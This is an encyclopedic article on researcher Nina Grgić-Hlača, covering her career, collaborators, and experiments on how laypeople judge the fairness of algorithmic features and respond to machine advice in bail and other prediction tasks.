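# Nina Grgić-Hlača: career and research on how people judge algorithmic decisions

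## Education, posts and collaborators

Nina Grgić-Hlača is a computer scientist who studies how people judge decisions that algorithms make or help to make, and how people respond to advice from machines. Many of her cases come from criminal justice. For instance, she has asked which facts about a defendant a program may fairly use to estimate the risk of a new crime, and how far a person deciding on bail follows such an estimate. Her field, algorithmic fairness, is the study of whether decisions involving algorithms are just and how to make them so. She mostly runs experiments with laypeople, whereas much of the field works with formulas and datasets.

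### Career

She took an MA in Information Science and Philosophy at the University of Zagreb in Croatia, then moved to Germany for doctoral research at two Max Planck institutes. Her joint advisers were Krishna Gummadi at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken and Christoph Engel at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn, which studies behaviour using economics and law. An undated speaker biography, *Nina Grgić-Hlača*, on the conference-talk site Underline lists the same degree, institutes and advisers.

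The biography gives no year for her MA, but she had probably finished it by 2016. That December, she was first author of *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, written with Gummadi and two others for a symposium on machine learning and the law in Barcelona. The paper is labeled "Notable Paper" in the publication list on Gummadi's web page, *Krishna P. Gummadi*. One co-author, Muhammad Bilal Zafar, was then Gummadi's doctoral student and had worked on how to train programs so that their errors fall equally on different groups. In the 2016 paper, Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors argued for also considering how a decision is made, because people often have a moral sense of whether it is fair to use a given piece of information at all.

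The same four people developed the idea in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), where Grgić-Hlača's only affiliation is MPI-SWS. She presented an experiment on bail at the Bonn institute in October 2019, and by 2020 she described herself as a doctoral student at both institutes. Her Bonn affiliation therefore began during her doctorate, and nothing indicates that it was a postdoctoral post.

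In the winter term of 2018/19 she was a teaching assistant for Human-Centered Machine Learning, a Saarland University course that Gummadi also lists among his own. MPI-SWS's *Lecture 12*, which is closely related to her research, covers how to choose a program's inputs so that it is accurate and people still regard it as fair. Extra inputs tend to raise accuracy but lower perceived fairness, and 30 candidate inputs allow more than a billion possible selections. In the summer of 2021 she taught a seminar at Saarland on machine-assisted decision-making, which ranked among the top five of 117 online courses in its faculty.

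In August 2019 she spoke at the summer intern workshop of the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley on how the experience of designing a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) affects people's views of fairness. The event's name suggests she was an intern there that summer, but her own list of activities mentions only the talk, not an internship.

Grgić-Hlača was still a doctoral student in 2023. By then she had become a co-organiser of a Max Planck initiative on law, technology and society. Two of her papers won prizes in 2022. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, which appeared online in May 2020 and at a conference in 2022, received the conference's New Horizons Award. A paper on explainable and accountable algorithms won a best student paper award at a workshop in Delft.

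Searches of public sources found no thesis title, no date for her doctorate and no new post after 2023. The university is also uncertain. Max Planck institutes do not confer doctorates themselves, and Saarland University is only a reasonable guess based on her teaching in Saarbrücken. The latest dated evidence comes from two 2025 papers. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) lists both institutes as her affiliations, as does the same group's *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, from May 2025.

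Two undated entries in the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* list her, one in Gummadi's group and the other at the Bonn institute without a job title. An undated staff list of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods has "Dr." before many of her colleagues' names but not hers, which is weak evidence that she had not yet received her doctorate when the institute compiled it.

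In January 2026 the Bonn institute became the Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics and announced, in *New Name, New Focus* (2026), that Engel had retired and his legal department had closed. Grgić-Hlača's present role is unknown, as is whether she kept a connection with the institute after these changes.

### Collaborators

Before turning to fairness, Gummadi worked on computer networks, including broadband access, cloud computing and peer-to-peer systems. He then studied social media and other systems in which large numbers of people interact through computers. He describes studying them by combining models built from data with surveys and experiments on users his group recruits online. Grgić-Hlača's research also combines these methods. Gummadi was teaching a course on bias and fairness in human and algorithmic decisions by the winter of 2015, and was a director of MPI-SWS in 2026,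 according to the institute's *News*.

Engel is a legal scholar who uses experiments. According to the Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics' *News*, his honours include an honorary doctorate from the University of Copenhagen for his work in law and economics and the lifetime award of the European Association for Law and Economics. His papers with Grgić-Hlača study problems that arise in courts. One tests a warning that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin requires when judges use a risk score in sentencing. The two also share economists' interest in incentives. In their bail experiment, some participants could earn money for accurate decisions and others for following the machine.

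Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher, held posts at the University of Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence when he published the 2018 paper on procedure with Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. He co-authored both the technical papers on fairness and the surveys that followed. Elissa Redmiles joined for the surveys. A version of Gummadi's page from about 2018 lists her among the graduate students and postdocs from outside the Max Planck institutes with whom he worked. Her two main papers with Grgić-Hlača are about why people consider a piece of information fair or unfair to use, and why they disagree.

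Gabriel Lima, now at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, began a different line of work with Grgić-Hlača. Lima is first author of six papers they wrote together between 2021 and 2025. The papers deal with blame and legal responsibility when machines cause harm and, more recently, with algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups. Meeyoung Cha, a former postdoctoral researcher with Gummadi, co-wrote the first four. Markus Langer, of the University of Freiburg, and Yixin Zou, Lima's colleague in Bochum, co-wrote the two from 2025.

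Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, worked with Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and his student Junaid Ali on a study of inconsistency, the tendency of different people to decide the same case differently. They asked people to estimate property prices and then revise the estimates with help from an algorithm.

The table lists the main papers. Computer scientists publish chiefly at conferences, so most of the venues are conferences and not journals.

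| Year | Paper | Venue | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* | AAAI (artificial intelligence) | Zafar, Gummadi, Weller |
| 2018 | *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* | The Web Conference | Redmiles, Gummadi, Weller |
| 2019 | *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* | CSCW (cooperative work and social computing) | Engel, Gummadi |
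| 2021 | *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* | Journal of Legal Analysis | Engel |
| 2021 | *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* | CHI (human–computer interaction) | Lima, Cha |
| 2022 | *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* | EAAMO (equity and access in algorithms) | Lima, Weller, Redmiles |
| 2022 | *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* | HCOMP (human computation) | Castelluccia, Gummadi |
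| 2022 | *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* | CHI | Langer, Hunsicker, Feldkamp, König |
| 2022 | *The Conflict between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* | FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) | Lima, Jeong, Cha |
| 2023 | *Blaming Humans and Machines* | CHI | Lima, Cha |
| 2023 | *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* | FAccT | Lima, Jeong, Cha |
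| 2024 | *(De)Noise* | CSCW | Ali, Gummadi, Wortman Vaughan |
| 2025 | *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* | CHI | Lima, Langer, Zou |
| 2025 | *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* | Preprint (May) | Lima, Langer, Zou |

### Concepts and data behind the studies

Grgić-Hlača's early papers are about choosing which features an algorithm uses. A feature is one piece of information about a person, such as age or number of prior offences. To build a program that predicts risk, engineers collect past cases with known outcomes, describe each person by a list of features, and let the program find a rule that links the features to the outcomes.

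Distributive fairness concerns outcomes, such as how errors or benefits fall on different groups, while procedural fairness concerns how a decision is reached. In Grgić-Hlača's work, procedural fairness mainly means the fairness of the features used to make the decision. She and her colleagues illustrated both kinds with bail in their slides for the 2018 paper. The outcomes are unfair if a court releases high-risk white defendants and detains low-risk Black defendants, and the process is unfair if the court uses the criminal history of a defendant's father. A program could have the same error rate for every group and still rely on the father's record, and removing that record would not guarantee equal error rates.

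Bail is the release of an accused person before trial, often on conditions or against a sum of money. A judge can go wrong by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by jailing someone who would not have. Some US courts consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In lecture slides on discrimination, Gummadi says that COMPAS is made by the company Northpointe, relies on a long questionnaire, and is used by judges and parole officers across the country. One item asks whether a parent was ever in jail or prison, so the father's criminal history is a realistic example.

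COMPAS became the standard case in the field after the US newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of it in 2016. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe used a different measure in its reply, arguing that the share of people at a given risk level who did not reoffend was similar for both groups.

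Both claims can be true. ProPublica's measure is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags as high risk. Northpointe's is the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who do not reoffend. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. Suppose also that in each group the tool flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and that 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 20%. In the second it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who do not reoffend, so the rate is 5%. The false discovery rate is 20% in both groups. As Lima and colleagues note, many fairness criteria in the literature are incompatible in this way, so someone has to choose between them.

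Researchers, including Grgić-Hlača, have used ProPublica's data since they were released. The data describe real defendants and record whether they were later charged with new crimes, so experimenters can check whether participants' predictions were right. The record is imperfect because it omits crimes that went undetected.

Most earlier research on algorithmic fairness was prescriptive. Researchers set a criterion, such as equal error rates, and trained programs to meet it. Grgić-Hlača's approach is descriptive. She asks people what they consider fair, and their answers are known as fairness perceptions. One reason to collect them, according to Lima and colleagues, is that developers and regulators can then bring algorithms into line with what the public expects. However, a majority can be wrong, or can approve of a practice that burdens other people. A survey can show that a formula conflicts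 with public opinion, but deciding which should change requires a further moral argument.

She usually runs vignette experiments, in which participants read short descriptions of a case, varied at random, and judge each one. In one of the 2025 studies, all participants read about an algorithm that scores defendants on their current charges and past record. They were randomly assigned one of four accounts of how it treats demographic groups, preceded by one of three introductions, making twelve versions. Because the versions are otherwise identical and randomly assigned, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the changed wording. The method is inexpensive and good at isolating causes, but participants usually lack a judge's training, and they respond to a short written description knowing that no one's liberty is at stake.

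## Which information people think an algorithm may fairly use

Anti-discrimination law tends to treat a piece of information as either sensitive or not. Grgić-Hlača's early papers instead treat this as a matter of degree, measured by how many people accept the information's use. In later work she asked why people accept or reject its use, and which people disagree.

### Scoring a set of features

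In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues define the procedural fairness of a program as the share of survey respondents who consider all of its features fair to use. Unfairness is one minus that share.

Suppose ten people judge two features. Two object to the first, and two, including one of the same people, object to the second. Each feature alone has a fairness of 8/10. Three people object to a program that uses both, so its fairness is 7/10 and its unfairness is 3/10.

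The measure comes in three versions. Feature-apriori fairness counts people who accept a feature without hearing how it affects the program's decisions. Feature-accuracy fairness adjusts for features that improve the predictions, counting everyone who would accept such a feature on that condition. Feature-disparity fairness adjusts for features that widen the gap in error rates between groups, counting only people who accept them even then. The authors added these conditions because people judge well whether information is private or a matter of choice, but are bad at guessing how it will affect decisions, which can be measured from the data.

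Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues surveyed 200 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about each of two datasets. One was ProPublica's Florida data, with nine features for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The other was the New York police's record of street stops in 2011, with 30 features for predicting whether the person stopped had an illegal weapon. The researchers did not define "fair" in the survey.

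In Florida, respondents were most willing to accept the current charge and the number of prior offences, less willing to accept a juvenile record, and least willing to accept age, sex and race. In New York, they were more willing to accept suspicion of a violent crime than "acting furtively", and least willing to accept sex and race. More people accepted a feature if it improved accuracy, and fewer did if it would produce more false alarms for one racial group, but the ranking of features stayed much the same.

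### Choosing features under a limit on unfairness

Nine features allow 512 possible selections, few enough to train a program on each. With 30 features, that is impractical, so Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues relied on their unfairness measure being submodular, which means that a feature never adds more unfairness to a large selection than to a smaller one contained within it. In the example above, adding the second feature to an empty selection raises unfairness by 2/10, but adding it to a selection that already contains the first raises it by only 1/10, because one of the two objectors has already been counted. Accuracy behaves in roughly the same way, since a new feature often repeats information already in the others.

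Rishabh Iyer and Jeff Bilmes had published fast approximate algorithms for such functions in 2013. The user sets a limit on total unfairness. The algorithm then assigns each feature a fixed amount of unfairness, finds an accurate selection within the limit, recalculates the amounts around that selection, and repeats. A second version sets a minimum accuracy and looks for the least unfair selection that reaches it. Because accuracy is only approximately submodular, the theoretical guarantees do not strictly apply. Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors therefore compared the results with an exhaustive search, using all nine Florida features and the 16 most informative New York ones, and found them close to the best possible.

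Requiring more fairness reduced accuracy on both datasets. In the paper's plots, accuracy on the Florida data runs from about 55% with no features to just under 70%. Adding the number of prior offences improves accuracy a lot with little loss of fairness, and details of the charge improve it a little more. The next large gain comes only when the limit on unfairness is raised to 0.55, where the best selection is prior offences and age, without the charge details. Age predicts reoffending well, but many respondents reject its use. Requiring that most people accept every feature would therefore exclude age and lose that gain.

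The measure is so strict that, on the Florida data, only a program with no features scored as perfectly fair, because every feature had some objectors. A long list of mildly unpopular features can also score worse than a short list with one very unpopular feature if different people object to each feature.

Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors also compared procedural fairness with distributive fairness, which they measured by adding the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people to the gap in false negative rates. Programs that scored high on procedural fairness had small gaps on both datasets. The features respondents accepted happened to be only weakly related to race, and the researchers do not expect the same result in general. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, by Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, describes a method that also penalises unfair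 features during selection but measures unfairness with six statistical metrics. The method needs no survey, but it cannot account for objections such as a breach of privacy, which do not affect error rates.

Grgić-Hlača has also worked more directly on outcomes. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), Till Speicher, Grgić-Hlača and five others used inequality indices from economics, which summarise how unevenly a population shares something such as income, to measure how unfair an algorithm's results are to individuals or groups. Under earlier definitions of individual fairness, an algorithm could only pass or fail.

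### Why people consider a feature unfair

The feature-selection method requires only a count of the people who object. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues studied people's reasons in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They drew on law, philosophy and social science to propose eight properties of information that might explain why people judge its use fair or unfair. They then surveyed 576 people in the US about ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. Each person used seven-point scales to rate how fair it was to use each kind in bail decisions and to what extent it had each of the eight properties.

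The table lists the properties and their statistical effects. For each one-point increase in a person's rating of a property, the last column shows the change in the odds that they consider a feature fair, with their other ratings held constant.

| Property | What respondents rated | Effect on odds of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes outcome | The feature can cause a breach of bail | × 1.29 |
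| Reliability | The information can be assessed reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volitionality | A person can change the feature by choice | × 1.18 |
| Caused by sensitive group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause the feature | × 1.03 (not significant) |
| Privacy | The information is private | × 0.95 |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | Using the information can harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
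| Causes vicious cycle | Using the information can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |

Relevance matters most by a wide margin. If a person is equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, one extra point of relevance raises the chance that they call it fair from 50% to 71%. An extra point of volitionality raises it to only 54%.

The two properties closest to discrimination had no significant effect, but most Mechanical Turk respondents considered five of the ten features unfair: criminal attitudes, neighbourhood safety, the criminal history of family and friends, quality of social life, and education. The authors conclude that worries about unfairness go well beyond discrimination. That seems right, but the ten features did not include race or sex, so the survey was unlikely to detect the cases where discrimination matters most to people.

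Respondents largely agreed on only two features. About 95% considered it fair to use the current charge, and 94% said the same of the defendant's own criminal history. They split almost evenly on personality, with 46% calling it fair and 44% unfair.

To find out where disagreement comes from, the researchers trained one formula to predict everyone's fairness judgments from their ratings of the eight properties. A single formula would fail for many people if they weighed the properties very differently. For the Mechanical Turk respondents, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing "fair". Most of its errors involved ratings near the middle of the scale. Respondents disagreed much more about which properties a feature had than about how to weigh them. They disagreed most about causes, such as whether a feature leads to crime or results from belonging to a protected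 group.

Grgić-Hlača and her coauthors infer that people share much of their moral reasoning and differ mainly over facts, which better evidence might settle. If so, a developer deciding whether to use a feature would do better to establish the facts about it and then apply that shared reasoning than to simply count votes.

The result could also mean that people who had already decided a feature was unfair rated its properties to match. Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues partly tested this with a separate survey that asked only about the properties, and the ratings were much the same. This suggests that asking about fairness did not distort the ratings, although respondents could still have judged fairness without being asked.

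The study also tested how much the results depend on who answers. Of the 576 participants, 196 were Mechanical Turk workers and 380 came from a commercial panel that roughly matched the US population in gender, education and politics. Liberals made up 57% of the Mechanical Turk workers and 37% of the panel. Both groups ranked the features similarly, but the odds of a "fair" rating were about 1.5 times as high in the panel, and its members agreed with each other less. A convenient online sample may therefore give a good idea of which features people prefer, but it is less reliable for estimating how many people accept a given feature, which is the number the feature-selection method uses.

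### Does the pattern hold outside bail?

Studies in this field often use US samples or focus on criminal justice. In *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place only in the US and eleven concerned criminal justice. People might well reason differently about decisions on loans or hospital beds.

Albach and James Wright tested this at the University of Alberta in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (2021). They surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The eight properties predicted fairness judgments with 78% to 88% accuracy, depending on the domain. A formula trained in one domain and tested in the others was right about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the pattern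 extends beyond bail, although the respondents still came from the same online marketplace.

The study also found that, in most domains, relevance alone predicted judgments about as well as all eight properties together. The same was true when Albach reanalysed the 2018 data. This raised a problem for the original explanation. Respondents may have taken "relevant" to mean that the information would improve the decision, or they may have used it as another word for "fair", in which case predicting one from the other explains very little.

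A further survey replaced the statement about relevance with a more specific one, that using the information would make decisions more accurate. Predictions of fairness judgments became somewhat worse in most domains, so some people had probably treated "relevant" and "fair" as synonyms. But in most cases the accuracy statement still predicted those judgments better than the other seven properties combined. Much of the original finding therefore seems to hold in a simpler form, which is that people tend to approve of using information they think makes decisions more accurate.

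This complicates the trade-off in the first paper. Removing an unpopular feature makes a program fairer by the apriori measure, but it can make the program less accurate, and Albach argues that people may then consider it less fair. The feature-accuracy measure partly allows for this, because it counts people who accept a feature once they know it improves accuracy. However, it does not measure what people think of the less accurate program without the feature.

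The respondents were mostly white and mostly male, and two results changed when Albach left out these larger groups. Without white respondents, accuracy was no longer the best predictor for hospital resources in the survey that included it, and the belief that the feature causes the outcome took its place. Without men, accuracy lost much of its predictive power for insurance. Results for the whole sample can therefore differ from those for the people a decision may affect most.

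### Politics and personal experience

In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima, Weller and Redmiles studied how such differences relate to people's backgrounds. In December 2021 they asked 329 US respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair it was to use each of eight features from ProPublica's data in bail decisions. The features were number of prior offences, description of the charge, degree of the charge (such as felony), juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, age, gender and race.

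Political leaning had the clearest effect on how acceptable people found the features. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point from one end to the other. The effect was largest for the juvenile record, at 0.35 points per step for felonies and 0.41 for misdemeanours. Gender was the only feature for which politics made no significant difference. However, all the political groups ranked the eight features in almost the same order.

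Respondents who had attended a bail hearing, either their own or that of someone close to them, gave lower ratings to juvenile felonies (by 0.82 points) and juvenile misdemeanours (by 0.70). Their average rating across all eight features did not differ significantly from that of other respondents. Fewer than 15% of respondents, or fewer than 50 people, had attended a hearing, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

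Age, gender, race, education, jury service, work in a legal profession and having heard of COMPAS had no significant effect on average ratings. Two weaker results appeared for single features. Men rated the use of race about a quarter of a point fairer than others did, and white respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.41 points less fair. Neither result deserves much weight, because the study tested ten characteristics against eight features, and 80 such tests would produce about four results of this strength by chance alone. The null results also need caution, since the study could have missed medium-sized effects of the rarer experiences.

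In the 2020 version of the study, which covered 203 Mechanical Turk workers and seven of the features, the effect of politics was almost identical, at 0.24 points per step. Men's average ratings were also 0.42 points higher than those of others, and people's own age, gender and race were related to whether they thought it fair to use those same characteristics. Neither of these last two results held up in the larger study, so the political effect is the most reliable of the three. Both studies show correlations, so they cannot establish that politics causes the difference.

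### Who should decide

The authors apply their findings to the boards that companies and governments set up to oversee algorithms. They suggest that in the US, political leaning may be among the most important kinds of diversity on such a board, with race and gender also worth considering. They also want boards to include people with direct experience of the decisions in question, such as those who have been through a bail hearing, alongside lawyers and computer scientists. Such members are hard to find. Although the authors made a special effort to recruit people with this experience for their survey, they made up fewer than 15% of participants.

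The case for a politically balanced board is fairly strong because the effect appeared in both versions of the study. Since the groups rank features alike, such a board might quickly agree on which features are the most doubtful and then argue about how many to exclude. The case for including members with direct experience has less data behind it. It also rests partly on a moral claim, which a survey cannot prove, that people who have lived with a decision know something about it that others do not.

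This advice is relevant to the objection that a majority can be wrong. The 2018 measure weights all respondents equally, so the people best placed to know the harm may have little effect on the result. For example, if every respondent who had attended a bail hearing objected to the use of juvenile records, and nobody else did, juvenile records would still score above 85% for fairness.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask, and they note that developers could apply the same measure to the judgments of experts or any other group. This leaves open who should choose the group. There is still a good reason to ask the public. The data alone cannot settle which features to allow, so someone has to decide, and a survey at least reveals objections that engineers might miss. It seems best to treat the results as evidence for people who must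 still choose a rule and give reasons for it.

### Formal criteria and public judgment

Recent studies have also looked at outcomes, testing whether the fairness formulas that computer scientists use match what people consider fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary program that detects cancer. In one example, a version trained only on patients of Race A is right 88% of the time, and a version trained only on patients of Race B is right 78% of the time. Participants rated three possible final systems: one that is 88% accurate for both groups, one that is 83% accurate for both, and one that keeps the gap.

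Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate versions were equally accurate or when they had no information about them. When the versions differed in accuracy, participants often thought it fairer to keep the difference. This is surprising, because in the example the third system is worse than the first for Race B and no better for Race A. The authors think participants saw the gap as legitimate, for instance because the task was harder for one group. Some may have rated which result looked realistic. The participants came from engineering mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn, so they may not think like the wider public.

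People may also want different fairness metrics for different features. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could choose from eight standard metrics or define their own. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Their own definitions were the second most common choice. Twenty participants used more than one metric, and two of them used four. One of these two chose a different metric for each of credit history, purpose, gender and being a foreign worker. A single error-rate criterion for the whole program would not capture these preferences, which suggests that asking about each feature separately, as Grgić-Hlača does, is useful for judging outcomes too.

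Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that such mismatches may arise because people judge a system by their own picture of how it works, including which features they think it uses, and this picture may be incomplete or wrong. This fits the 2018 finding that people disagree more about the facts of a feature than about how to weigh them. The group plans to explore this hypothesis through interviews with people such as caseworkers and applicants before testing it in experiments.

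## How people respond to advice from a machine

In courts that use a risk tool, a judge sees its output and then decides who goes to jail. Machine advice is an algorithm's prediction or recommendation shown to a person who makes the final decision, so its benefit depends on how that person uses it. Grgić-Hlača published four experiments on how people respond to such advice between 2019 and 2024. Participants usually answer on their own first, then see some form of advice and can change their answer.

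### Predicting reoffending with a program's help

For *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi used Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to recruit 103 people in the US who said they had served on a jury. Participants read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from the ProPublica data, which listed each defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. They said whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw a program's prediction, and answered again.

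The researchers asked for predictions instead of bail decisions because laypeople differ in how strongly they favour jail, which would have made the results harder to interpret. They trained their own program on the Florida data because the way COMPAS calculates its scores is not public. They told participants that the program was right 68% of the time, which is close to COMPAS's accuracy.

The advice had little effect. Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6%, and 340 of these changes followed the advice. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, but they would have done better by copying the program every time. The effect was small partly because participants already agreed with the program in 72% of cases. When they disagreed, they switched to its answer about a fifth of the time.

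Two thirds of the changes were towards predicting no new crime, which would favour bail. Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors had expected people to be more open to lenient advice, because criminal law presumes innocence. There may be a simpler explanation in their counts. Participants predicted new crimes much more often than the program did, so the program was the more lenient of the two in most disagreements. There were 1,149 of these, and the advice reduced them by 210, or 18%. The program was harsher in the other 309, and the advice reduced those by 80, or 26%. So participants who disagreed with the program gave way at least as readily to harsh advice as to lenient advice. The reported difference is also not significant at the usual threshold once the analysis allows for differences between the 50 cases.

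A second study tested whether people follow advice more once they can see how good it is. After each case, 100 new participants learned whether the defendant had reoffended. In some groups the early advice was mostly correct, and in others it was mostly incorrect, mostly lenient or mostly harsh. None of this had a detectable effect on how far people followed the program, even though they got far more feedback than real judges do. But each group had only 20 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

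In a third study, another 100 people could earn money. Participants who gained 20p for each correct answer and lost 20p for each wrong one followed the advice no more than unpaid participants did. Raising the penalty for one type of error to 50p changed people's initial predictions. They predicted a new crime less often when the 50p penalty was for false alarms and more often when it was for missed crimes, but they were no more responsive to the advice.

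Paying people to agree with the program did make them follow its advice more. Two groups earned 10p whenever their answer matched the advice, whether or not it was right, and they changed about 14% and 16% of their answers. In the first group, a correct departure from the advice earned 50p and a wrong one cost 20p, so departing paid off for anyone with at least a 43% chance of being right. In the second, a correct departure earned 20p and a wrong one cost 50p, so the chance had to be at least 86%. The second group should therefore have followed the advice much more, but the difference was too small to be significant. Participants seem to have responded more to the general message that following the program pays than to the odds. Accuracy in the second group reached 64.5%, the highest of any group but still below the program's.

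### The warnings required in Wisconsin

The 2019 participants knew how often the program was wrong partly because the researchers wanted to imitate a legal requirement from the case of Eric Loomis. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending on all three of the tool's charts, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The trial court referred to the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

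Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because the tool's method is a trade secret and its scores describe groups of similar people instead of the individual. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must also carry five warnings:

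- The tool is proprietary, so the court cannot learn how it calculates the scores.
- The scores rely on group data and cannot identify specific high-risk individuals.
- The tool uses a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population.
- Studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Its developers designed it to help prison authorities make decisions after sentencing.

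A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the warnings would fail because they tell judges to be sceptical but not how much to discount a score, and most judges lack the knowledge to work this out. The comment also pointed to anchoring, the tendency to base a judgment on any available figure, even a poor one.

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the effect of a court's warnings about machine advice on 878 US laypeople with jury experience, again using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and their confidence, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also became no better at recognising who would reoffend.

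The authors then tested whether this result depended on the details of the design. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made almost no difference, even when the authors also told participants how inaccurate the predictions were. The warnings still had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the prediction before forming their own view, or when more of the cases involved violent crime.

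Only the combination of feedback, payment for accuracy and strong graphical warnings clearly changed participants' behaviour. Without the warnings, the effect was small and weakly significant. With all three, participants followed the advice less, but they departed from it more often when it was closer to the truth.

These results support the prediction in the *State v. Loomis* comment, at least for laypeople, but only part of its reasoning. If the main problem were that readers do not know how far to discount a score, telling them its accuracy should have helped. People seem able to accept that a prediction is doubtful, adjust their estimate a little, and still make the same yes-or-no decision. A warning strong enough to change that decision makes them distrust the tool in general, without helping them see which predictions are wrong. However, the experiment was about bail, and the court's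 rule is about sentencing, where a small change in a risk estimate could matter more because a judge can shorten a sentence by a few months.

### Machines that make human mistakes

Two equally accurate programs can make different mistakes. Many computer scientists recommend building programs that complement people by being right where people tend to be wrong. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi tested whether people would follow such a program's advice.

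The researchers used three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, and predicting whether a person at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. First, 305 people answered 50 questions on one of these tasks without help, which showed which questions people find hard. The researchers then created artificial advice by reversing some of the correct answers. A "human-like" program was wrong only on questions that most people got wrong, an "anti human-like" program was wrong only on the easiest questions, and a third kind made its errors at random. For each task, they made one set of programs as accurate as a majority vote of the first group (60% for reoffending) and another set that was 84% accurate.

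Another 596 people each worked with one program. On the first 25 questions, they learned after each answer whether they and the program had been right. On the next 25, they got no such feedback but earned or lost ten cents per answer.

People rated the human-like programs as more useful and more predictable than the anti human-like ones. They also estimated that the human-like programs were about six percentage points more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate. When a human-like program disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, compared with 26% for an anti human-like program.

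Yet the anti human-like programs changed more answers overall, because people disagreed with them more often. In 100 answers, a person disagreed with a human-like program about 26 times and switched about 11 times. With an anti human-like program, they disagreed about 57 times and switched about 15 times. This also explains the 2019 result, where lenient advice changed more answers mainly because people disagreed with it more often.

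Anti human-like programs improved the accuracy of people's answers slightly more than human-like ones did, but the difference was only just significant. They also fell much further short of what they could have achieved if people had taken all their good advice and none of the bad. People were more willing to take both good and bad advice from human-like programs. The paper's estimates imply that they accepted 47% of a human-like program's correct objections and 34% of its incorrect ones, compared with 36% and 12% for an anti human-like program. The authors do not think that either kind helps people tell good advice from bad. The 12% figure is unsurprising because an anti human-like program makes its mistakes on easy questions, where most people have good reason to trust themselves.

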